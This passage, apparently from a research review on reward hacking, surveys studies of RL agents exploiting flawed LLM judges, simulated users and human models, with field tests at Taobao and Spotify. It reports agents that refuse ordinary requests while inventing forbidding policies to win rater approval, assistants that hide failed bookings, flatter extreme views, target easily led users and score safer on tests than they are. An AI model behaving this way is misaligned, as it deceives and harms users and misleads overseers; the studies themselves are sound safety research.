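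In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the product identified the flaw that the agent exploited first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn a reward, so an accepted fake scores well above the typical attempt. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety. Agents exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three hard-problem runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the worthless answers in the agent's earlier training data. Without planting, such answers were extremely rare, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

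A judge that is too harsh can also do damage. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned half a point. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model was given new questions about former states whose capitals it had known, including the Roman Empire, and it said "I don't know" to 98% of them. When the researchers blocked those words, it answered 94% of the questions it had refused correctly.

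These refusals don't make the judge's score differ from the true score, just as the car's waiting where it could safely merge doesn't. Combining five judges by majority vote barely helped, because the judges shared the error.

Mistakes about single answers spread much less. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but its answers to other questions changed little. A judge that favoured long answers, however, made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Yue and Vance explain that the form of an answer does not depend on the question, so an agent can reuse it anywhere.

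### Surface features that raise scores

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a set format. In six of eight settings, the agent learned to add the feature while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The agent began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, and sooner when good answers tended to contain the feature anyway. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the agent scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

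Ordinary language-model judges have biases of their own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained agents on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a checklist. Three stronger models then checked the marking. Of the checklist items for which the agent had newly gained credit, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. Often the item required two things and the answer contained only one. With a more accurate judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

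The checklist was also flawed. The three models preferred the agent trained with the more accurate judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained agent on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered accuracy by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something, so the problem is mostly a badly specified reward rather than exploitation of the judge.

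A confident tone can have a similar effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small judge model's overall verdicts on moral arguments matched its verdicts on their rhetoric more closely than its verdicts on any other quality, although its rhetoric verdicts were the worst at predicting what people preferred. The agent trained on this judge became more decisive but no better at moral judgement.

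OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures than for other answers to the same tasks. The habit then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI reports no true score for these answers, and occasional mentions of goblins are harmless, but the case shows that a small preference in a reward can affect a model well beyond the setting the reward was meant for.

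Higher scores from a judge can also reflect real improvement. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language-model judges preferred the trained agent in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The majority of human annotators preferred the trained agent in 50.7% of comparisons and the untrained agent in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The human test was small and the annotators were not experts, but they agreed with the judges that the trained agent was better.

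### When the true rater is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models. Their true rater was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to match its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the true rater on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when agents trained on its scores.

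| Judge | Agreement with true rater | Did agents reach and keep a high true score? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, immediate score, with a checklist from the true rater | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the true rater | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the true rater | 89.3 | Yes |

How often a judge agreed with the true rater on ordinary answers did not predict whether agents would exploit it. When judges scored immediately, agents came close to the top mark while their true scores fell, and a KL penalty did not prevent this. Judges that had copied the true rater's reasoning appeared to solve the problem, since the judge's score and the true score rose together.

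Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, the agent followed a strategy it had learned, which was to refuse an ordinary request, invent a policy that forbade it and praise its own refusal. The true rater gave these answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The agent also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

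A model used as the true rater therefore has the same weakness as a held-out model in a swap test: it may share the error that the agent has found. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which similarly tracks a training judge and a stronger judge, points out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make their curves diverge. A judge that is always generous therefore won't cause a false alarm, but the comparison can still miss an error that both judges make about new kinds of output. Even when the true score falls, people might not think the output has become worse.

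Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their true and fitted raters were all GPT-3 models, so the raters' errors may be correlated, and that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the true rater and what people want. Their curves could therefore understate how much an agent exploits a reward model fitted to real people's choices. Scoring against an answer key avoids this problem but works only for questions with a definite answer.

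### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Users can also rate an assistant themselves, for instance with a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained assistants on such ratings from simulated users. The main assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the same model played the users in most settings. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The experiments had no true rater, so another language model labelled most of the harmful behaviour.

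| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
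| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The assistant had already received safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, whose background descriptions suggested that they either were easily led or made their own decisions. Only the easily led users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful wishes. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage those wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

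Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are easily led, a random sample of 50 would include none of them 36% of the time, and one or two would hardly change the average rating. With the same 2%, standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful replies as good for the user.

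Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's results on the standard tests, so the assistant looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to spot.

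### A flaw in the simulator or a weakness in people?

These assistants exploited a flaw in their simulated users if real people would rate the same replies differently. There are good reasons to think that some would. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, and they call the advice setting unrealistic because the risky choice leads to a good experience. A real person trying to stop drinking might well resent an assistant that suggests another drink.

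But some of the simulated ratings are plausible. A real customer can't see that a booking has failed either, and may be satisfied until the day of the flight. In that case the simulated customer is accurate, and the problem is that the rating was collected too early. Agreeing with users would probably get better ratings from real people too, since Huang found that people pushed back much more often when an assistant challenged their beliefs than when it endorsed them.

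El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a milder case with people. They trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. With one Llama model, the gain carried over to people almost exactly. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 55.9% of the time, and human participants chose it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

It is less clear that deception caused this gain. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, too small a change to explain most of the preference. Participants also never bought the product, so they had no chance to discover a false claim and regret their choice. In another task, El and Zou had models write social media posts about news. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with a Qwen model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with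 the Llama model. They did not test these posts with people.

The booking result therefore looks like a weakness that real people share, while the advice result looks more like a product of the simulation. How far the therapy-style chat result applies to real people depends on whether even one user in 50 would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues did not test this with real users, which they say would be costly and might be unethical.

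## Studies with human participants

Tests with people avoid the main weakness of swap tests, because a real person can't share a human model's errors. But these tests are slow and expensive. Researchers usually run them on only two or three finished agents, so they can't see whether an agent's score with people peaked earlier in training.

### Negotiators that people walked away from

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to haggle. Two players exchange messages to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

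The researchers recorded 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning to negotiate with the frozen original, which served as the human model. They also tried agents that plan during the negotiation. Such an agent drafts ten messages, uses the human model to simulate how the negotiation might continue after each, and sends the one with the highest expected score.

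| Agent | Score with the human model | Deals reached with the human model | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with the human model by 1.7 points, but with people the agent scored 0.4 points less than the imitator. The 0.4-point difference could be chance, but none of the 1.7-point gain carried over. With people, the agent earned slightly more per deal than the imitator (6.4 points against 6.2) but closed fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing reward beats imitation with people too, which is true of planning alone but not of the average score after reinforcement learning.

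The agents that pursued reward tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked better on the human model than on people, who often chose to end without a deal rather than give in, even though they then scored no points. This is unusually good evidence of exploitation, because the researchers identified a behaviour that earned the reward and saw people respond to it differently. Low stakes may have made it easier for people to walk away. In the recorded games, workers were paid $0.15 per game, plus $0.05 for a maximal score.

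The agent that combined both methods often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from the recordings, where such messages usually appear at the end and the other player rarely bargains further. People write "I agree" because the bargaining is over, but the human model predicts that writing it will end the bargaining. Tang and colleagues found the same error in driving predictors, which treat a car's bold plan as evidence that the other driver is yielding.

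Another tactic did work on people. In one negotiation, the agent asked for four books that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as if making a concession and got all 10 points. The human partner was fooled too, so this is manipulation rather than exploitation of a flaw in the human model.

### A rough human model or none

Self-play avoids the errors of a human model by not using one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether this is an improvement. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points.

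The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and used behavioural cloning to make a human model from each half, one for training and one for testing. One agent began by training with copies of itself and gradually switched to the training model as its partner. Others trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of other learning agents.

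The agents that had never trained on human data scored far lower with the held-out human model than with agents of the same kind, and they struggled to match even a cloned human model in the agent's role. The agent trained with the cloned model did much better. Its advantage was smaller with real people, but it still scored higher in most kitchens, and the difference was statistically significant in some.

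Carroll and colleagues describe how an agent trained by self-play can fail with a human partner. The agent is well placed to deliver a finished soup and the human to add the last onion to another pot, but the human goes for a plate instead. The agent expects its partner to make the best move, so it assumes the human will turn back for the onion and fetches a plate too. An opponent's mistake usually helps the agent in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players.

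In two kitchens, a planner also computed a near-optimal response to the cloned model, without learning. This worked well when the planner had the exact model of its partner. When it instead had the model cloned from the other half of the human data, it could do much worse because the two cooks got stuck. An agent closer to the best response can therefore be more fragile, although the cooks in these tests never varied their moves, which makes getting stuck more likely. Later methods, such as Fictitious Co-Play, keep self-play but train the agent with many different partners.

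Two other early studies compared human models by their results with real people. In 2018, Kreyssig and colleagues trained some dialogue agents with an agenda-based simulator and others with a neural simulator that had learned from recorded dialogues. The second group did better with real users. In 2017, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reported that real students did not clearly learn more from a fractions tutor with a new teaching policy than with the usual one, although one student model had predicted they would. The researchers proposed testing a policy on several student models before giving it to a class.

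### Two assistants and 283 people

In 2026, Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulator by training assistants that differed in nothing else. They built four user simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The basic role-playing simulator invents the whole conversation.
- The second role-playing simulator starts from a real user's opening message and invents the rest.
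- The third does the same but also receives a random persona, such as a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator starts from a real opening message too, and it learned to write the later ones from about 269,000 real conversations.

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. The researchers trained a copy of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, using roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns per copy. The same two language-model judges supplied the reward for every copy.

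Human participants then compared three assistants: one trained with the basic role-playing simulator, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and the original, trained with neither. Each of the 283 participants chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. Ties count as half a win.

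| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 on the judges' scale when tested with that same simulator. People noticed no overall improvement, though the confidence interval includes both a small benefit and a small harm. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear but modest gain, and about four in ten people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply.

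In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but sometimes found its writing too long or too literary. They liked the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts and tidy structure, but complained that it was stiff and full of bullet points.

### Exploitation or too little practice?

Exploitation would make a training gain disappear with real people, but distribution shift could too. Suh and colleagues therefore also swapped the simulators. The table shows the judges' average scores. The last row gives the scores for a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations with other assistants and used only for testing.

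| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with role-play and real opening | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
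| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, test only | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 20.0 points with the simulator it was trained on, but only 11.9 with the simulator used only for testing. Some of what it learned therefore depended on its training simulator, as one would expect if it had exploited that simulator's errors.

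But the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the basic role-playing simulator, which it had not trained with. If the role-playing simulator had a weakness that an assistant could learn to exploit, the assistant trained with it should score higher on it than the other assistant, but it doesn't. Distribution shift explains this more easily. The role-playing simulator's cooperative replies may have given its assistant too little practice with vague or awkward users, while the other assistant could handle both these users and cooperative ones.

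The effect of conversation length also points to lack of practice. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator with the one trained on role-play with real openings. The first assistant's lead grew with each turn in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator but stayed about the same in those with the role-playing simulator.

Neither result rules out exploitation, because two assistants can earn the same score, one by a trick and the other by being helpful. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure with people to distribution shift, but they also say that role-play training rewarded a narrow range of behaviour specific to the simulator. Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they don't identify a message that works on the simulator and fails with people.

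The judges may also be at fault. Even with the test-only simulator, they scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points above the untrained one, yet people had no preference between the two. The same judges supplied the reward in training, so the assistant may have learned something they overrate, perhaps the tidy structure that participants found stiff. Testing with a different simulated user would not reveal this, because the judges stay the same. The mismatch could also come from a difference in tasks, since people judged only writing tasks and the simulated conversations covered many topics.

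### Openings, personas and size

The human-judged comparison also has a confound. The basic role-playing simulator generated its own opening message, while the fine-tuned simulator used a real one. The 57.3% win rate therefore combines the effects of realistic openings and realistic follow-ups.

To separate them, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which each assistant writes only the last reply. Three other language models, rather than people, checked the replies against a list of about 11 requirements per conversation, and the assistant whose reply met more requirements won.

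| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play, 14B | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real opening, 14B | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas, 14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 14B | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
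| Fine-tuned, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Real openings alone helped, since the assistant trained with them beat the one trained with basic role-play in 55.2% of comparisons. Realistic follow-ups mattered as well, since that assistant lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 60.0% of comparisons.

Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained with real openings alone, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Personas may help more in longer conversations, since the persona-trained assistant scored 2.1 points higher with the test-only simulator.

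Using a larger role-playing simulator brought no statistically significant gain, even when the model was newer and more capable. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, and the resulting assistant beat the one trained with the smaller simulator 56.8% of the time. Going from 7 to 14 billion made no clear difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently without writing more like a user. Fine-tuning lets a larger model use its extra capacity to learn how users write, and the larger fine-tuned simulators did predict real users' messages better.

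The choice of simulator made no significant difference in maths or coding. The gap between the assistants trained with the fine-tuned and basic role-playing simulators was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by role-playing games at 11.8 and editing at 10.2. Suh and colleagues think that success in maths and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, which neither simulator taught. Even training with the fine-tuned simulator produced no significant change in the assistant's numerical accuracy or code correctness. The lack of a difference between the simulators therefore doesn't show that role-play is a good way to train a coding assistant.

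Some of these gains may not require a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant on real conversation histories, rewarding each reply separately and using no simulated user. On WildBench, it beat every role-play-trained assistant and tied with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. The benchmark favours this method because it also tests single replies to fixed histories. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the simulator-free assistant. The researchers did not test the simulator-free assistant with people.

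### Role-play that helped writers

The year before, in *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant with GPT-4o-mini role-playing the user, and this training succeeded with people. Suh and colleagues later took the instructions for their basic role-playing simulator from *CollabLLM* but got the opposite result.

Wu and colleagues wanted assistants to ask useful questions instead of answering vague requests at once. A question earns little if the reward covers only the next reply. They therefore simulated how the conversation might continue after each reply and scored the whole conversation:

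$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first term measures success at the task. For documents, it is the similarity between the finished text and a real article that serves as the simulated user's target. For code, it comes from running tests, and for maths, from checking the answer. The second term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The third is an engagement score from 0 to 1, given by a language-model judge.

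In the human study, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a document with one assistant over at least eight turns. The assistant was the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained version. Compared with the original, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut participants' time by 10.4%. Participants scored their document at least 9 out of 10 in 56.9% of cases with the trained version and 39.3% with the original.

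People also needed 15.6% less time with the trained assistant than with the model that was only told to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. A participant also reported having to repeat information to the trained assistant, which is a milder form of the same fault. A patient simulated user would tolerate this, and a judge that rewards engagement might even encourage it, but one comment is not enough to establish exploitation.

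### Building houses with a partner

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a human model that used very little human data. Its assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from the player's actions. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change.

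The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight human models. Two were trained without the recordings to build as efficiently as possible. Three used behavioural cloning. The other three combined cloning with search to choose moves that advance the building and that a person would be likely to make. The table shows one model of each kind. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on people's moves when they built alone, so lower is better.

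| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | | 80% | 95% |

The cloned model predicted single moves best but built too slowly because its small errors added up. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its pace close to that of people. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with efficient builders performed worst, and training with cloning plus search gave the best results.

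Sixteen people tested the assistant trained with the last model in the table. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

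The experiment doesn't show how much the human model contributed, because none of the other seven assistants was tested with people and the imitation-trained assistant differed in its whole training method.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in the source of the reward explain part of the disagreement. In the negotiation game, the agent scores only if its partner consents, so a partner who gives in too easily directly raises the agent's score. In Minecraft, a program compares the blocks with the plan, so a misplaced block counts as wrong however cooperative the human model is. An assistant could still come to depend on a human model that works unusually fast or reveals the plan unusually early, but it has less to gain from the model's mistakes.

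CollabLLM falls between the two. An overly helpful simulated user could raise the task score by revealing details of the target article, but the finished text still has to resemble something a person wrote. Suh and colleagues' reward had no such requirement. Their judges rated general helpfulness, which leaves more room for replies that score well with a language model but seem ordinary to a person.

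Wu and colleagues also simulated only a few turns ahead. They tried one, two and three turns, and favoured two as a compromise between benefit and computation. Suh and colleagues simulated whole conversations of up to five turns, which gave the simulator's errors longer to accumulate. They suggest branching short simulations from real conversations as a remedy.

The two studies also measured success differently. In CollabLLM, each person worked with one assistant and rated the document and the experience at the end, so a good early question could count in the assistant's favor by improving the document or saving time. Suh and colleagues asked people to choose between two replies at every turn, where a question may look less useful than a complete draft. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so an assistant could lose the benefit of its question if people picked the other reply.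 This design may have hidden some of the value of role-play training, though it did not prevent the other assistant from winning.

The studies also differ in the assistant's size and family, the model behind the simulated user and the training tasks, so either result could be specific to its combination. Wu and colleagues didn't train an assistant with a fine-tuned simulator, so their success doesn't show that role-play is as good as fine-tuning. An experiment that trained one assistant with each pairing of simulator and reward, and had people judge all four in the same way, would give much better evidence about the cause.

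### What short, paid sessions can miss

Suh and colleagues had at least 90 participants and 450 decisions for each pair of assistants, so they could measure a win rate to within about 4 percentage points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many participants. Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 participants, which was enough to distinguish a rating of 3.1 from 1.7 but too few to compare two assistants of similar quality.

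Small samples are also likely to miss harm to unusual people. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target the 2% of simulated users who were easily led. If the same share of real people were vulnerable, a random sample of 16 would have a 72% chance of including none of them.

Participants also had to continue for a minimum number of turns, five in Suh and colleagues' study and eight in Wu and colleagues', so they could not abandon a tiresome assistant early and still complete the study. Suh and colleagues found that role-playing simulators almost never end a conversation when a real user would. An assistant that exploited this flaw would do better with paid participants than with ordinary users, who can leave at any time.

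The sessions were also short. Going by median times, practice and conversation took about 20 minutes in the study by Suh and colleagues, and a conversation averaged 28 minutes in CollabLLM. People can notice a stiff style or a repeated question in that time, but the sessions are too short to show whether a personal statement impressed anyone, or whether a user who liked the assistant at first grew tired of it. People may also learn to handle an agent over time. Someone who negotiated with the stubborn agent every week might find a way to make it concede, or might stop negotiating with it.

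Writing and block-building also carry little risk for the participant, so the results don't show how people would respond to an agent when a mistake could cost them money or injure them.

### A person at the steering wheel

For a driving policy, the equivalent experiment replaces a simulated driver with a person. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) describes a platform for this, in which a person drives a simulated car with a wheel and pedals while planning software drives other cars on the same road. The platform records the encounter, including manoeuvres such as aggressive cut-ins, so that researchers can reuse it as a test. Bi and Wang built it because existing simulators often rely on recordings, offer no good way for a person to take part live, or need a lot of computing power.

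The platform's demonstration used two planners, one based on the IDM and one that samples possible paths and reacts to the traffic. Neither had trained against a human model, so the demonstration did not test for exploitation. However, researchers could use the platform to test the merging car without anyone getting hurt. If the car has learned to push in because simulated drivers always brake, it should collide more often when a distracted person is driving behind it.

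Such a test would need many encounters, since drivers rarely fail to brake and each participant can drive for only a limited time. The platform also gives the planner a prediction that the person's car will keep its current speed and steering. A car that had learned to rely on others braking might behave differently with that prediction than it did in training, which would make any change in its collision rate harder to interpret. And participants who know a crash is simulated may brake later than they would on a real road.

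## Field tests in recommendation, conversation and traffic

People in a field test are shopping, listening to music or driving to work, usually without knowing which policy they are dealing with. They spend their own money, and they can leave when they lose interest, which paid participants often can't. Online services mostly run field tests as A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service and compare outcomes such as sales. Those outcomes can show that a policy trained on simulated people works, but they seldom show why it works.

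### Simulated customers at Taobao

Before building their simulator, Shi and colleagues had a search engine that acted at random serve some of Taobao's real customers. This made it easier to compare the simulator with the real site later. They built the simulator from about 400 million of the resulting records. A standard generative network kept producing the most common kinds of customer, so they changed its training to favour variety and match the mix of customer types in the records. They also trained the simulated customers together with a model of the search engine, to help the customers respond realistically to engines other than the recorded one.

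In the simulator, the engine receives a customer's features and request and returns a list of numbers that sets the order of the products. It earns 1 point if the customer buys something and 0 otherwise. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version with 27 numbers between −1 and 1, and objects that the engine's choices don't affect what the user does next. This is partly right, because although the results page affects whether a simulated customer buys, turns the page or leaves, the simulator draws the next request at random after a purchase or a departure. An engine that annoys a simulated customer therefore loses one sale, whereas a real customer might stop coming back.

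Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulated customers were most realistic when a new policy resembled the recorded engine's. A powerful learning algorithm could easily find policies that did well in the simulator but poorly on the real site. Keeping new policies close to the recorded engine's would avoid this but also rule out much improvement. The researchers also could not directly measure how close a new policy was, because the recorded engine's policy is unavailable in practice.

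They did know that most of the recorded actions were small, meaning that the list of numbers $a$ had a small length $\|a\|$. They therefore reduced the reward for larger actions, a method they call the action norm constraint:

$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho\,\max\{\|a\| - \mu,\; 0\}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the length at which the reduction begins and $\rho$ sets how steep it is. Shi and colleagues used $\mu = 0.01$ and $\rho = 1$. With an action of length 0.51, a purchase earns 1/1.5, or about 0.67 points, so the policy gains only if the simulator predicts at least 50% more purchases. The longer the action, the larger the predicted increase has to be. Length is a crude measure of familiarity, because a short list of numbers can still be a combination that rarely appears in the records.

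On the real site, the policy trained with the constraint produced more sales than one trained without it, by both value and number of items. This is fairly direct field evidence that some of the unconstrained policy's simulated gains were false, because both policies learned in the same simulator with the same basic algorithm. The constraint could also have helped by making training steadier. Comparing the two policies' simulated scores would help to separate these explanations, but Shi and colleagues compare them only by live sales.

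They also tested their approach against two policies that learned from the records without a simulator. One imitated the actions that had preceded purchases. The other did the same, but also learned to avoid actions that had not led to a purchase and favoured small actions. Customers bought something on 9.6% and 9.8% of the result pages from these policies, and on 10.1% of the pages from the policy trained in simulation. Revenue rose by more than 2%.

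Shi and colleagues give no margins of error for the purchase rates. The result suggests that simulation made better use of these records than two simple kinds of imitation did, but it does not suggest that simulation beat Taobao's usual engine.

Simulated customers can also go out of date. Shi and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. They repeated this with customers made by behavioural cloning. The policy trained on cloned customers lost its advantage faster, and after a month it did worse than choosing at random.

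### Why rarely seen items can look too good

A shop or streaming service has many items that few people have tried, and a recommender trained on a learned user model tends to overvalue some of them. Suppose listeners finish a popular song 60% of the time, and the data contain so many plays that the estimate is exact. The catalogue also has 100 obscure songs, each with ten recorded plays, that listeners would finish 40% of the time. The chance that listeners finished at least seven of the ten plays is about 5.5% for any one obscure song, but the chance that this happened for at least one of the 100 is over 99%. A recommender that ranks songs by their recorded rates will therefore almost always choose an obscure song over the popular one, and listeners will finish it only 40% of the time.

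This is the optimiser's curse, with the largest errors where there is the least data. Real user models predict from features such as tempo and genre rather than estimating each song separately. This averages out some of the noise but gives similar songs similar errors. If a model overrates one type of obscure song, the recommender can fill a playlist with songs of that type.

Ordinary logs add a bias that more data would not remove. A recommender plays children's songs mostly to people who want them, so the logs show that most listeners finish these songs. If the user model lacks the information the old recommender used to pick those listeners, it will predict that everyone likes children's songs. A driver model will likewise overestimate how often drivers yield if it learns from merges that people attempted only in front of drivers who looked willing to yield.

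Taobao's random search engine and Spotify's shuffled playlists both reduce this bias, though some real customers get worse service while the companies collect the data. Spotify also narrows the agent's choices. A listener picks a type of music, such as indie pop, and the agent chooses from a pool of tracks already assigned to that type. The agent therefore can't exploit an error about a track outside the pool, but it can still make many mistakes within it, because a pool of 1,000 tracks allows about $10^{89}$ different playlists of 30 tracks, by Tomasi and colleagues' count.

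### Spotify's two listener models

Tomasi and colleagues built two models of a listener. The simple model predicts whether someone will finish a track from features of the track and the listener. The sequential model also uses the earlier tracks in the session and the listener's reactions to them. The sequential model was more accurate, but agents had more trouble learning from it, so the researchers trained their main agent with the simple model and kept the sequential one for testing.

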